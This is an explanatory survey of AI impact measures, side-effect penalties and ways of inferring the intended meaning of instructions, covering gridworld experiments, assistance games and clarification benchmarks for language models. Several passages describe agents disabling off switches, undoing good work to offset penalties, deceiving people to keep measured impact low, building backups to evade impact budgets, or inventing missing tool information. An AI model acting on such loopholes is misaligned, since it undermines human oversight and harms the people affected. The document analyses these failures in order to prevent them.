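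This measure fails because weather is chaotic, so tiny differences grow very large. Suppose the agent's fan shifts some air by 1 mm and the difference doubles every two days. After 60 days, it has grown to more than 1,000 km. By then, the fan has rearranged the air over much of the planet, and deliberately causing a hurricane would add little to the total.

The designer could count only effects that the agent can foresee. This would penalize the agent for deliberately causing a hurricane and ignore the fan's unpredictable effects on the weather. But it might let the agent release a poison as long as the agent couldn't tell who would be hurt.

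### Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare probabilities instead of positions. Their objective is

U = u − μR

where u is the score for the task, R is the penalty for impact and μ is its weight. They give u a maximum that the AI can approach without much difficulty and put no upper limit on the penalty, so that the AI can't make up for an enormous impact with an enormous number of paperclips.

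The baseline is a world in which the AI never starts. The signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is that it doesn't.

Using probabilities to measure impact helps with chaotic effects. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he ate apricots instead of biscuits. Alice wins a very close election. They argue that the AI's impact should still count as low, because any number of small events could have swung the result. Nobody could have predicted that apricots would help Alice, so her chance of winning was about the same with or without the AI.

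Their first version of R uses a list of millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on every listed fact belong to the same cell. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

R = max_w |P(V_w|X) − P(V_w|¬X)|

where V_w is the list of values in world w. Suppose the list has only two yes-or-no facts, which gives four cells, each with a probability of 25% if the AI stays off. If the AI changes these to 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%, R is 0.01. If it makes one of the facts certain, the probabilities become 50%, 50%, 0% and 0%, and R is 0.25.

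This penalty is a difference in probability, so it has no unit. It depends heavily on how finely the list divides the worlds. With 30 independent yes-or-no facts, there are over a billion equally likely cells. An AI that makes one fact certain doubles the probability of half the cells and rules out the rest. No cell's probability changes by more than one in a billion, so the penalty is almost zero. Adding up the changes over all the cells and halving the total would give 0.5 with either list. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work.

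Their second version uses a large set of utility functions, ideally including everything people might care about. For each function, they calculate the difference between the expected score given that the AI started and the expected score given that it didn't. The penalty, R, is the largest of these differences. R is measured in utility, so somebody has to put all the functions on a common scale.

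The third version measures how hard the AI is to detect. If no trace remains of someone who lived in 19th-century London, that person probably had little impact. Suppose an ideal observer receives a random share of all the data about the world 50 years from now and compares two hypotheses, that the AI started and that it didn't. The measure is the share the observer needs before the data become ten times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. A larger share means a lower impact, so the penalty has to fall as the share rises.

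All three versions need a value for μ. A designer could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might still do nothing after a million reductions, then become dangerous at the next one. There may also be no safe value, since even the news that an AI had acted could affect economic policy and later AI research.

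They therefore suggest exempting one desired effect from the impact measure. For example, an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and if the AI stays off, a random device picks one instead. People later announce whether the recommended stock did best. The AI may make an announcement of success more likely, but the world after its successful recommendation must resemble the world after a lucky random one.

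### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the situations that an agent can no longer bring about. They first define how reachable state y is from state x:

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

Here, π is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y under that rule, and E is the expected value. The discount γ is above 0 and at most 1. If γ is 1, R(x; y) is the highest probability of ever reaching y. If it is 0.99, reachability falls by 1% for each extra step. The penalty is then

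d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, S is the set of all states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state y in S. The maximum with 0 means that only losses count. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus β × d, where β is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose an agent starts in the top left square of a two-by-two grid and has to collect wire from the bottom right. A glass jar in the top right square breaks if the agent steps there. Both routes take two steps, so without a penalty the agent has no reason to avoid the jar. The grid has seven possible states, with three positions for the agent while the jar is intact and four once it is broken.

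From the starting square, the agent can reach all seven states. Breaking the jar makes three of them permanently unreachable, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 3/7, or about 0.43. Stepping down has no penalty. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for breaking the jar is about 0.42, and the penalty for stepping down is about 0.007 because it puts some states one step further away.

With γ = 1 and no chance events, this measure is a count of lost states, divided by the total. With a discount it becomes a measurement, because each state can contribute any amount from 0 to 1. Both versions depend on which states the model lists, as the same broken jar shows when γ = 1:

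| What the model distinguishes | States | States lost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's position | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Position and whether the jar is intact | 7 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Position and ten possible patterns of broken glass | 43 | 39 | 0.91 |

In the last row, 36 of the lost states are other patterns of broken glass, which nobody wants. If the model also tracked every speck of dust, one step across the floor could make almost all earlier states unreachable. Every action would then have nearly the same penalty, as with the count of variables.

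Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently, with weights that an agent could learn from human feedback. This would deal with the glass patterns, but people would have to say which states they value. The exact formula compares every pair of states, which is impractical outside small grids, so they propose using a representative sample of states.

### Attainable utility preservation

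Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, use goals instead of states. As Turner explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), the agent should preserve its ability to do many different things without having to know the true human goal. The designer provides extra goals, called auxiliary reward functions. The agent doesn't pursue them, but it loses points for changing how well it could:

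PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s)

Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal, with later rewards counting for slightly less. ∅ is doing nothing, R is the reward for the task, λ is the weight of the penalty, and the sums run over the auxiliary goals.

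Suppose the grid with the jar has three auxiliary goals, each worth one point for every step it is met. To keep the arithmetic simple, Q is the most points the agent could collect over ten steps, without discounting.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Step down | Step onto the jar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the jar intact | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Stand in the starting square | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Stand in the jar's square | 9 | 8 | 10 |

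Stepping down changes the three amounts by 0, 1 and 1, and stepping onto the jar changes them by 10, 1 and 1. SCALE is 10 + 10 + 9 = 29, so the scaled penalty is 2/29 (0.07) for stepping down and 12/29 (0.41) for stepping onto the jar. The agent again goes round the jar.

This is measured in points of reward, and dividing by SCALE removes the unit, so doubling every auxiliary reward doesn't change the penalty. But adding one point per step to each goal raises SCALE to 59 and cuts the penalty for breaking the jar to 0.20, although no goal has changed in substance. Turner and colleagues show that this problem disappears if SCALE is instead the penalty for some mild action. The penalty also depends on the list of goals. If the jar goal appears twice, the penalty rises from the original 0.41 to 22/39, or 0.56. The list of states affects the penalty indirectly, because no goal can refer to the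 jar if the model leaves it out.

Improvements count as impact because a formula that penalized only losses would allow an agent to disable its off switch. An agent can achieve almost nothing once it is switched off, so one that expects this would improve its prospects on nearly every goal by disabling the switch. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing improvements can also hold the agent back from changes that people want.

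### A budget in paperclips

The weight λ is hard to choose because nobody knows what one unit of impact is worth. Turner's 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an earlier version of the proposal, suggests using a paperclip as the yardstick. A small device makes one clip when it receives a signal, using very little energy. The agent calculates the penalty for sending this signal and calls the result ImpactUnit. Its utility for a plan is

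u − Σ PENALTY/(N × ImpactUnit)

where u is the task utility, between 0 and 1, the sum runs over the steps in the plan, and N is the budget. With N = 50, the agent can have roughly as much impact as making 50 clips with the device.

Suppose ImpactUnit is 0.0002, so N × ImpactUnit is 0.01. A plan with a total penalty of 0.004 loses 0.4 and can still be worthwhile. A plan with a total penalty of 0.02 loses 2, so doing nothing is better, because u can't exceed 1. The formula therefore limits total impact as well as penalizing it in proportion to its size.

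In this version, PENALTY covers every utility function that a computer could calculate from the agent's observations, and gives less weight to those that need longer programs. The designer doesn't have to list states or goals, but the choice of programming language affects the weights. No real machine could do the full calculation, so any working version has to use a small set of goals.

ImpactUnit has no fixed size. If the shop has little electricity left, making one clip takes away a larger share of what the agent could still do, so the unit grows and so does the budget. An agent could therefore get a larger budget by wasting electricity. To prevent this, Turner adds a penalty of 1.01, enough to outweigh the gain from any task, to every action that the agent expects to raise the unit. The agent also sets ImpactUnit to the smallest value above zero that it has calculated so far.

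A very small unit causes the opposite problem, because dividing by a number close to zero makes the penalty enormous. Suppose a penalty is normally about 1, but has a one in a billion chance of being 10¹⁵ because its denominator is tiny. The expected penalty is then about a million, and the agent would devote all its effort to making this remote possibility less likely. Turner replies that ImpactUnit should shrink along with the other penalties, since the same circumstances affect both. If ImpactUnit reaches exactly zero, every action gets the 1.01 penalty and the agent stops. The agent can also always avoid further penalties by doing nothing.

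Turner recommends starting with a small N and raising it until the agent becomes useful. He acknowledges that nobody will know what plans a larger budget allows until they try it. Armstrong and Levinstein have the same difficulty with μ.

### Choosing a baseline

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines. The first is the agent's starting state. They tested it in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can never return to the starting state, so it can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

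The second baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline can encourage offsetting, in which the agent undoes its good work. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the agent, the vase would have stayed on the belt and broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent loses points for it at every step. To avoid this penalty, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

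The third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

A simple stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and when it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Both research teams therefore project the two outcomes forward, assuming in each that the agent does nothing from then on. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, so with this baseline it could spill coffee over its passengers without a penalty.

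The researchers trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 rounds with each combination of penalty and baseline, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the undesired one. The table gives the results for relative reachability with a discount. In the third test, the agent has to move a box without pushing it into a corner.

| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Never acting | Stepwise inaction |
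|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | high | 0 | high |
| Box | 0 | close to 1 | close to 1 | close to 1 |

In the sushi and vase tests, the agent behaved well without any penalty, and a penalty with the wrong baseline made it behave worse. An older measure, which depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, scored 0 in the box test with every baseline. Moving the box in any direction incurred the maximum penalty, so the agent had no reason to avoid the corner.

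For each test, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that did best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw. The results therefore show that a suitable weight exists for each test, but a designer without such a measure might not find it.

Turner and colleagues ran five tests on similar grids. In each test, the agent had to avoid a different action: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. They used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random value between 0 and 1.

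| Agent | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation with planning | 5 |
| The same, but penalizing only losses | 4 |
| The same, with never acting as the baseline | 4 |
| The same, with the starting state as the baseline | 3 |
| Attainable utility preservation without planning | 4 |
| Relative reachability | 3 |
| No penalty | 2 |

Random goals worked surprisingly well, and as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together. The tests don't show that goals measure impact better than states, because relative reachability also used a different baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with their design choices. Their planning agents also had a perfect model of the grid, which no agent in a real workshop would have.

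### Pink cars

Offsetting is harder to prevent when the task is supposed to have consequences. Suppose an agent has to paint every car in a town pink while changing as little else as possible. People noticing their pink cars counts as a change, which the agent could reduce by damaging their eyesight. An agent that cured cancer could similarly bring the death rate back to its old level by killing other people.

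Exempting every consequence of completing the task would allow too much. If the agent used self-copying paint, for example, the paint might go on to cover the houses. A designer who wants to exempt people's surprise but not the spreading paint has to say which consequences are acceptable, and impact measures were supposed to make this unnecessary. For a simple job, a short list of permitted consequences might be enough. Designers could also use the measure to rank a plan's effects by size, so that people could review the largest before the agent starts.

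The stepwise baseline removes the reward for undoing a finished action, but the agent can still prepare in advance, for example by building a machine that will later hide the effects of its work. *Towards a New Impact Measure* proposes a further check that adds the 1.01 penalty to any action that doesn't make the task more attainable than doing nothing would. Damaging people's eyesight doesn't help the agent paint cars, so the check would block it. But the check requires a plan described in small steps, because a broad action such as "go to the shop and buy paint" could include unwanted steps.

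### Two agents with no impact

Suppose two machines receive the same order, and each will do the whole job if the other stops. Each compares its plan with a world in which it does nothing. In that world, the other machine makes all the clips and causes all the damage, so each machine calculates its own impact as close to zero. Together, they could fill the town with factories and incur almost no penalty. A single agent could create the same situation by first building a backup.

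Armstrong and Levinstein use a similar arrangement deliberately. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. One AI, Alice, calculates the horizontal coordinate for aiming the laser, and another, Bob, calculates the vertical one. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. But both AIs are on, so the laser hits the asteroid. The method fails if either AI can see that the other is working.

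They also warn that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but call this a patch for one problem and not a general solution. A designer could instead measure the AIs' combined impact against a world in which all of them do nothing. This requires a complete list of the AIs, including any backups they have built.

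### Turner's case against comparing states

In the essay *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner argues that an event has an impact on people when it changes how well they can get what they want. He thinks researchers went wrong by asking instead how much two states of the world differ. Losing your keys changes the physical world very little but can matter a great deal to you. A reader adds that moving a pile of money from the moon to another star system would be a huge physical change but wouldn't affect what anyone on Earth can buy.

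One reader objected that an agent would then need a detailed understanding of human values, and that impact measures would add little once researchers knew how to provide it. Another replied that a less precise understanding may be enough. Maximizing a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic, but preserving people's ability to achieve slightly wrong goals would probably also preserve their ability to achieve the right ones. The results with random goals support this reply, though only on small grids.

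Another objection is that if impact depends on what people expect to attain, an agent can keep it low by deceiving them. For example, it could distract a driver who is about to realize that the road leads off a cliff. A reply under the essay concedes that the formulas aren't yet right enough to use as an explicit objective.

The formula for attainable utility preservation can also miss effects on other people, because it uses the agent's abilities as a proxy for theirs. If an agent locks the storeroom and keeps the key, it may still be able to do everything it could do before, but the shopkeeper can no longer get in.

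### Side-effect measures for language-model agents

Few published studies apply these measures to language-model agents. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly checked whether such agents take risky actions during tests. Some use simulated tools so that mistakes do no harm, and others add a guard that blocks hard-to-reverse actions.

These checks usually record whether a harmful action happened, not how much the agent changed. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), for example, an agent completes a harmless scripted task and keeps a memory of it. The researchers then test whether, in a new session, the agent takes an irreversible action without asking the user or running a check that would reveal a problem. They compare this with its behaviour without the memory. By this standard, deleting one file and deleting a thousand could both count as a single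 failure.

The rule in *LCO*, which subtracts a score for potential side effects from progress on the task, is closer to an impact measure. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable utility formula more directly. Several smaller language models score each action the agent is considering and a cautious alternative. The penalty is the sum of the differences between each model's two scores. It therefore measures a change in the models' evaluations, and a side effect that all of them miss adds nothing to the penalty.

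Their method also adjusts the weight of the penalty as the agent works. If the designer accepts harmful actions 10% of the time, each harmful action raises the weight nine times as much as each harmless one lowers it. In ten 100-step runs of a text adventure game, avoidable ethical violations fell from 21.5% without a penalty to 10.9% with a target of 10%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. The method is a practical way to set a weight that earlier researchers had to guess, but it learns from violations after they happen. Overman and Bayati accept that it is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

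## Can the intended reading be written into a formal objective?

An instruction to make "1,000 paperclips" has many readings and a formula has to pick one, so the designer has to decide what the customer would want. A designer who accepts that people will be surprised by their pink cars, but does not accept paint on their houses, has made the same kind of decision. The difficulty depends on how often the formula must match what the person meant.

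Suppose a formula gives a score of 1 when there are at least 1,000 detached steel clips, each weighing 0.8 to 1.2 g and able to hold ten sheets of paper for a minute. It could meet any of three standards:

- The everyday standard is agreement in ordinary cases. The formula meets it if the customer would accept whatever a normal workshop makes to satisfy it.
- The search standard is agreement about every outcome that a strong optimizer could bring about. The formula fails if the agent finds a toxic coating that improves the clips' grip.
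- The new-model standard is agreement after the agent has replaced its model of the world, perhaps with one in which nothing clearly corresponds to "detached".

A formula can meet the new-model standard but fail the search standard. One example is a score based only on sensor readings when the agent can tamper with the sensors.

### The argument from context and purpose

The case against writing the intended reading into a formula goes as follows:

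1. The words of an instruction allow several readings.
2. The speaker's context and purpose select one of them.
3. The purpose depends on what people value.
4. A formula that leaves out those values will therefore sometimes select the wrong reading.

The evidence for the first premise is strong, since "two glasses of water in the soup" can describe glassware or a volume.

The second premise is usually true. In Snyder's soup example, the recipe settles which reading Mary follows. But sometimes the speaker has never thought about the case at hand. For example, a customer who has never heard of toxic coatings has no view about them until somebody asks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so there may be no existing preference for a formula to express.

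*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives an example that supports the third premise. A self-driving car has to find an efficient and safe route, but "efficient" could mean fast, short or free of tolls. The car would be perfectly safe if it never left the garage, so somebody has to decide how much risk a journey is worth.

The step to the conclusion is weaker. A formula can record a decision without containing the values behind it. A speed limit of 30 reflects how people weigh lives against time, but a program needs only the number to obey it. Similarly, "500 ml of water in the pot" gives the right result for Mary's soup without mentioning taste or broken glass. The formula goes wrong only in cases that the recorded decision doesn't cover. The number of such cases depends on what the agent can do, so the argument is weak when applied to a simple machine but strong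 when applied to an agent that can act freely in the world.

### Stipulating the details and restricting the actions

For a narrow task, the designer can define what the instruction means. The kitchen robot's order could specify the kind (drinking water from the cold tap), the unit (millilitres), the relation (490 to 510) and the scope (poured loose into this pot before 6 p.m.). Soares, who described the enchanted broom, defends this approach for safety-critical software in a talk that his institute, MIRI, published. He recommends starting with precise goals of limited scope instead of vague instructions that try to cover all of morality.

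However, stipulation settles only the questions somebody thought to ask. For example, the kitchen order doesn't specify how the robot should get past a child standing at the sink.

The designer can also restrict what the agent can do. Suppose a water dispenser has a single valve that releases water in steps of 50 ml, up to one litre. There are only 21 possible results, including no water, and the cook can check the formula against every one. If the formula is right for all 21, it meets the search standard for this machine, because a search has no other results to find. Checking every result soon becomes impossible as the number of options grows. A robot that makes ten choices in a row, with 20 options each time, has about 10 trillion possible plans.

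Desai and Riedl make the same point with a chess program. "Win the game" is a complete specification if the program can perceive only the board and move only the pieces, but a program that can act beyond the board might distract its opponent or seize extra computing power.

They also argue that online commerce already restricts agents through APIs, the sets of requests that one program accepts from another. An agent told to buy two pints of blueberries for at most $4 each can do so only if the shop's software allows it. These restrictions prevent many strange actions, but they don't do much to limit amounts. Most pizzerias' software would accept an order for a thousand pizzas unless somebody has set a maximum.

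### How agency law interprets an instruction

People who work for others also receive incomplete instructions, and agency law has a rule for interpreting them. This area of law covers relationships in which one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), part of an online law textbook, quotes the rule from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American common law.

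If the agent knows what the principal means by certain words, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the agent should read them as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the agent's duty to the principal. The agent may also do whatever is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them at the time. For example, a driver hired to take a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf.

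In one of the textbook's cases, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books and sign the contracts. The seller turns out to be Paul's enemy from school and adds a clause that sends any claim over the old bullying to private arbitration. Adam has no authority to agree to this clause, because no reasonable person would think an instruction to buy books included giving up the right to a trial over something unrelated.

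The same rule can set a budget when the instructions don't give one. In Desai and Riedl's example, an employer tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services that cost $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had the authority to do this, given the urgency and the lack of other directions, but a $5,000 helicopter would be much harder to justify.

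Unlike a stipulated formula, this rule can deal with plans that nobody listed in advance. But it relies on the judgment of a reasonable person, which includes the values that the formula lacks. Courts also usually apply it after something has gone wrong. Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly to software, which can't consent to a relationship or fear a lawsuit. Instead, they use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and recommend that developers include the agent's duty of loyalty in AI training. A machine that followed the rule would have to predict what a reasonable person would think, and it would probably have to learn how to do that.

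### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat its written objective as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt and grass, and it later encounters lava. Her objective has no penalty for lava, but a version with a large penalty would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so the missing penalty is not evidence of whether she wants the robot to drive through lava.

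The same reasoning applies to numbers. Suppose a manager writes "at least 1,000 clips a day" when the shop's only machine can make no more than 1,000. "Exactly 1,000" would have led to the same behaviour, so when a faster machine arrives, the agent shouldn't assume that 5,000 clips a day are welcome.

To formalize this, write w̃ for the written objective, w for a possible true objective and M̃ for the test environment. S(w) is the expected score, according to w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the tests. The probability that a designer who wants w would write w̃ is

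P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β × S(w)) / Z(w)

where β represents how good the designer is at writing objectives. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every objective the designer could have written. Without it, a candidate that gave high scores to all behaviour would look likely whatever the designer wrote. The robot combines this with its initial probabilities:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃ | w, M̃)

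where ∝ means "is proportional to". Two candidates that give the same scores in the tests keep the same relative probability as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way listeners work out implicatures.

Uncertainty alone does not make an agent careful. Suppose an agent earns a point per clip, and its designer tested it in a shop that had only steel wire. In a new shop, it could also strip the telephone cable from the walls to make 3,000 more clips. The agent estimates a 50% chance that the cable is free to use and a 50% chance that the designer would subtract 5,000 points for stripping it.

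| Plan | Score if the cable is free to use | Score if the cable matters | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the steel | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Use the steel and the cable | 4,000 | −1,000 | 1,500 | −1,000 |

An agent that maximizes the average of several objectives strips out the cable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as pursuing one average objective, so the calculation no longer reflects the agent's uncertainty. They instead have the agent choose the plan with the best worst case, which here means leaving the cable alone.

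Worst-case planning depends on the zero point of each utility scale, which is arbitrary. If the designer adds 6,000 to both scores in the column where the cable matters, the worst cases become 1,000 for the steel and 4,000 for the steel and cable, and the agent strips the walls after all. The scores therefore need a common reference point, such as the outcome of doing nothing or the behaviour in the tests. Using the behaviour in the tests worked best in the researchers' trials, perhaps because the new maps were similar to the old ones.

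"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers for each square. The designer built the reward from samples of the familiar terrains. Robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning avoided lava much better than robots that took the reward literally. Both kinds of robot did less well when a program first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. A robot that took the reward literally could head for lava that the program had mistaken for the target. Inference was harder for inverse reward design because its candidate objectives used the 50 numbers, while the behaviour it had to explain was based on the labels.

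These results are encouraging for the search standard because the robots coped with a danger that nobody had listed. But the method makes a robot avoid anything unfamiliar, including, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, a giant pot of gold. The method also needs a candidate objective close to the true one. The researchers suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

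### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which the agent has a reason to ask. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described one version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. They try to maximize

J = E[Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ)]

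where the sum runs over the steps t. R is the shared reward, s_t is the state of the world, a_t^H and a_t^R are the actions of the human and the assistant, and γ gives later rewards slightly less weight. θ (theta) stands for the human's goal. For a paperclip order, θ could record whether the customer wants exactly 1,000 clips or at least 1,000.

The reward depends on the real goal, not the customer's opinion, so the assistant gains nothing by convincing the customer that a bad job was a good one. It gains from asking a question if the answer is likely to improve its work enough to justify the interruption.

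*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the assistant should infer from an action depends on how the human generally behaves. An order for "1,000" may mean any number nearby if the customer always orders in thousands, but it probably means exactly 1,000 if the customer often orders amounts like 970 or 1,030.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistance game in a version of the building game Minecraft. The assistant had to help a human build a house without seeing the human's plan. The space was only 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but it allowed more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct block earned a point and each wrong one lost a point.

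A standard training method produced an assistant that placed almost no blocks, since most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero instead learns to predict the goal and the human's next actions, and plans with those predictions. The researchers compared it with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper. With a simulated person, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
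|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Trained by imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained with an assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant could also learn an amount from a correction. When it had built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

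The assistant's success depended on a good model of how people build. Simulated people who only maximized the reward worked much faster than real players and predicted their actions poorly. The best models combined planning with imitation of recorded games. It also mattered that the assistant and the human shared the same reward. The researchers tried training an assistant only on the reward from its own actions, but warned that such an assistant might stop the human from acting in order to do the work itself.

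The players had a complete blueprint on their screens, but a customer who orders clips may not have decided what to do about spares. Tan and colleagues argue that learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Preferences also change with time and context. For broader assistants, Tan and colleagues recommend that the people affected agree on standards for what a good assistant should do. These standards resemble the duties in agency law, and someone must still judge what a good assistant would do with an unusual order.

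*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who play a game repeatedly, and gives efficient methods for both to learn. The measure of performance is how far the pair's total reward falls short of a fixed fraction of what the best joint strategy would have earned.

### Guessing, covering both readings or asking

Suppose a manager tells an agent to "put 20 chairs in the two halls". The agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the reading "20 in total" and 0.1 to "20 in each hall". It could act on the likelier reading and put ten in each hall. It could put 20 in each hall, which satisfies both readings if extra chairs are acceptable. It could also ask the manager.

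Let L be the loss if the agent guesses wrong, e the cost of the 20 extra chairs and c the cost of asking. If the manager always answers correctly, the expected losses are

guess: 0.1 × L

cover both readings: e

ask: c

The best choice is whichever is smallest, which depends on the event:

| Event | L | Guess | Cover both | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rehearsal | $50 | $5 | $40 | $10 | Guess |
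| A public lecture, with the manager hard to reach | $1,000 | $100 | $40 | $80 | Cover both |
| A wedding with expensive hired chairs | $1,000 | $100 | $400 | $10 | Ask |

With these probabilities, asking is better than guessing whenever a wrong guess is more than ten times as bad as asking a question. If the agent were 99% sure, a wrong guess would have to be more than 100 times as bad for asking to be better.

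Worst-case planning ignores these probabilities. An agent that planned this way and couldn't ask about the wedding would spend $400 to avoid a possible loss of $1,000, even if there were only a one in a million chance that the manager wanted 20 chairs in each hall.

An agent can't always cover both readings. If fire rules mean that the manager wants exactly 20 chairs in total, no arrangement satisfies both. The calculation also depends on the agent's probabilities. If managers who say this mean 20 in each hall 40% of the time, guessing at the lecture has an expected loss of $400 instead of $100.

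Both readings could also be wrong, since the manager might want 20 chairs added to the ones already there. Asking "20 in total or 20 in each hall?" could miss this, while asking "How many chairs should each hall have when I've finished?" would reveal it.

### Do language models ask?

In *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), language models often recognized ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but overwhelmingly gave direct answers when simply asked to respond. The study used ambiguous questions, unambiguous ones, and ambiguous ones that the researchers had clarified. A separate model classified the responses as direct answers, refusals or clarifying questions. Supplying relevant documents made the models even less likely to ask for clarification.

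Other tests had similar results. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that ten language models asked too few questions on a benchmark called ClarifyMT-Bench, and that the problem grew worse as conversations went on. When another benchmark, Noisy-ToolBench, removed information that agents needed to use software tools, the agents tended to invent it. An agent that books the chairs without knowing the date might make one up.

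An agent can do well on such tests by asking about everything, which would be useless in practice. *AgentAbstain* guards against this by pairing each case where an agent should hold back with a similar one where it should act. *LHAW* (2026) removes details from long tasks and lets the agent question a tool that has access to the original instructions. It varies how burdensome the agent believes questions to be, and measures how much the agent's performance improves per question. This is closer to the decision about the chairs, where the value of asking depends on the burden it imposes.

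Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models told to ask clarifying questions either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method rewards a question by how much the reply raises the log probability of the correct answer. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A separate reward encourages the model to ask when a query is ambiguous and to answer when it isn't.

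A model can also choose the right reading and then fail to keep to the number, like the models that exceeded their stated token budgets. A short program can help by counting the chairs in an order and blocking any order for the wrong number, but it can't determine whether the manager meant 20 in each hall.

### From ordinary requests to strong optimizers

Good performance on ordinary requests is direct evidence that a model meets the everyday standard. If a model interprets 1,000 randomly chosen orders without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on orders of that kind is below 0.3%.

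Testing a formula on random plans gives only weak evidence that it will work as an objective, because an optimizer doesn't choose plans at random. Suppose the formula wrongly approves one plan in a million. Someone who tests a few thousand random plans will probably find nothing wrong. An agent that compares 10 billion plans will encounter about 10,000 bad ones that the formula approves, and if any of them scores higher than every good plan, the agent will choose a bad one. Limiting the search or restricting the available actions reduces this danger.

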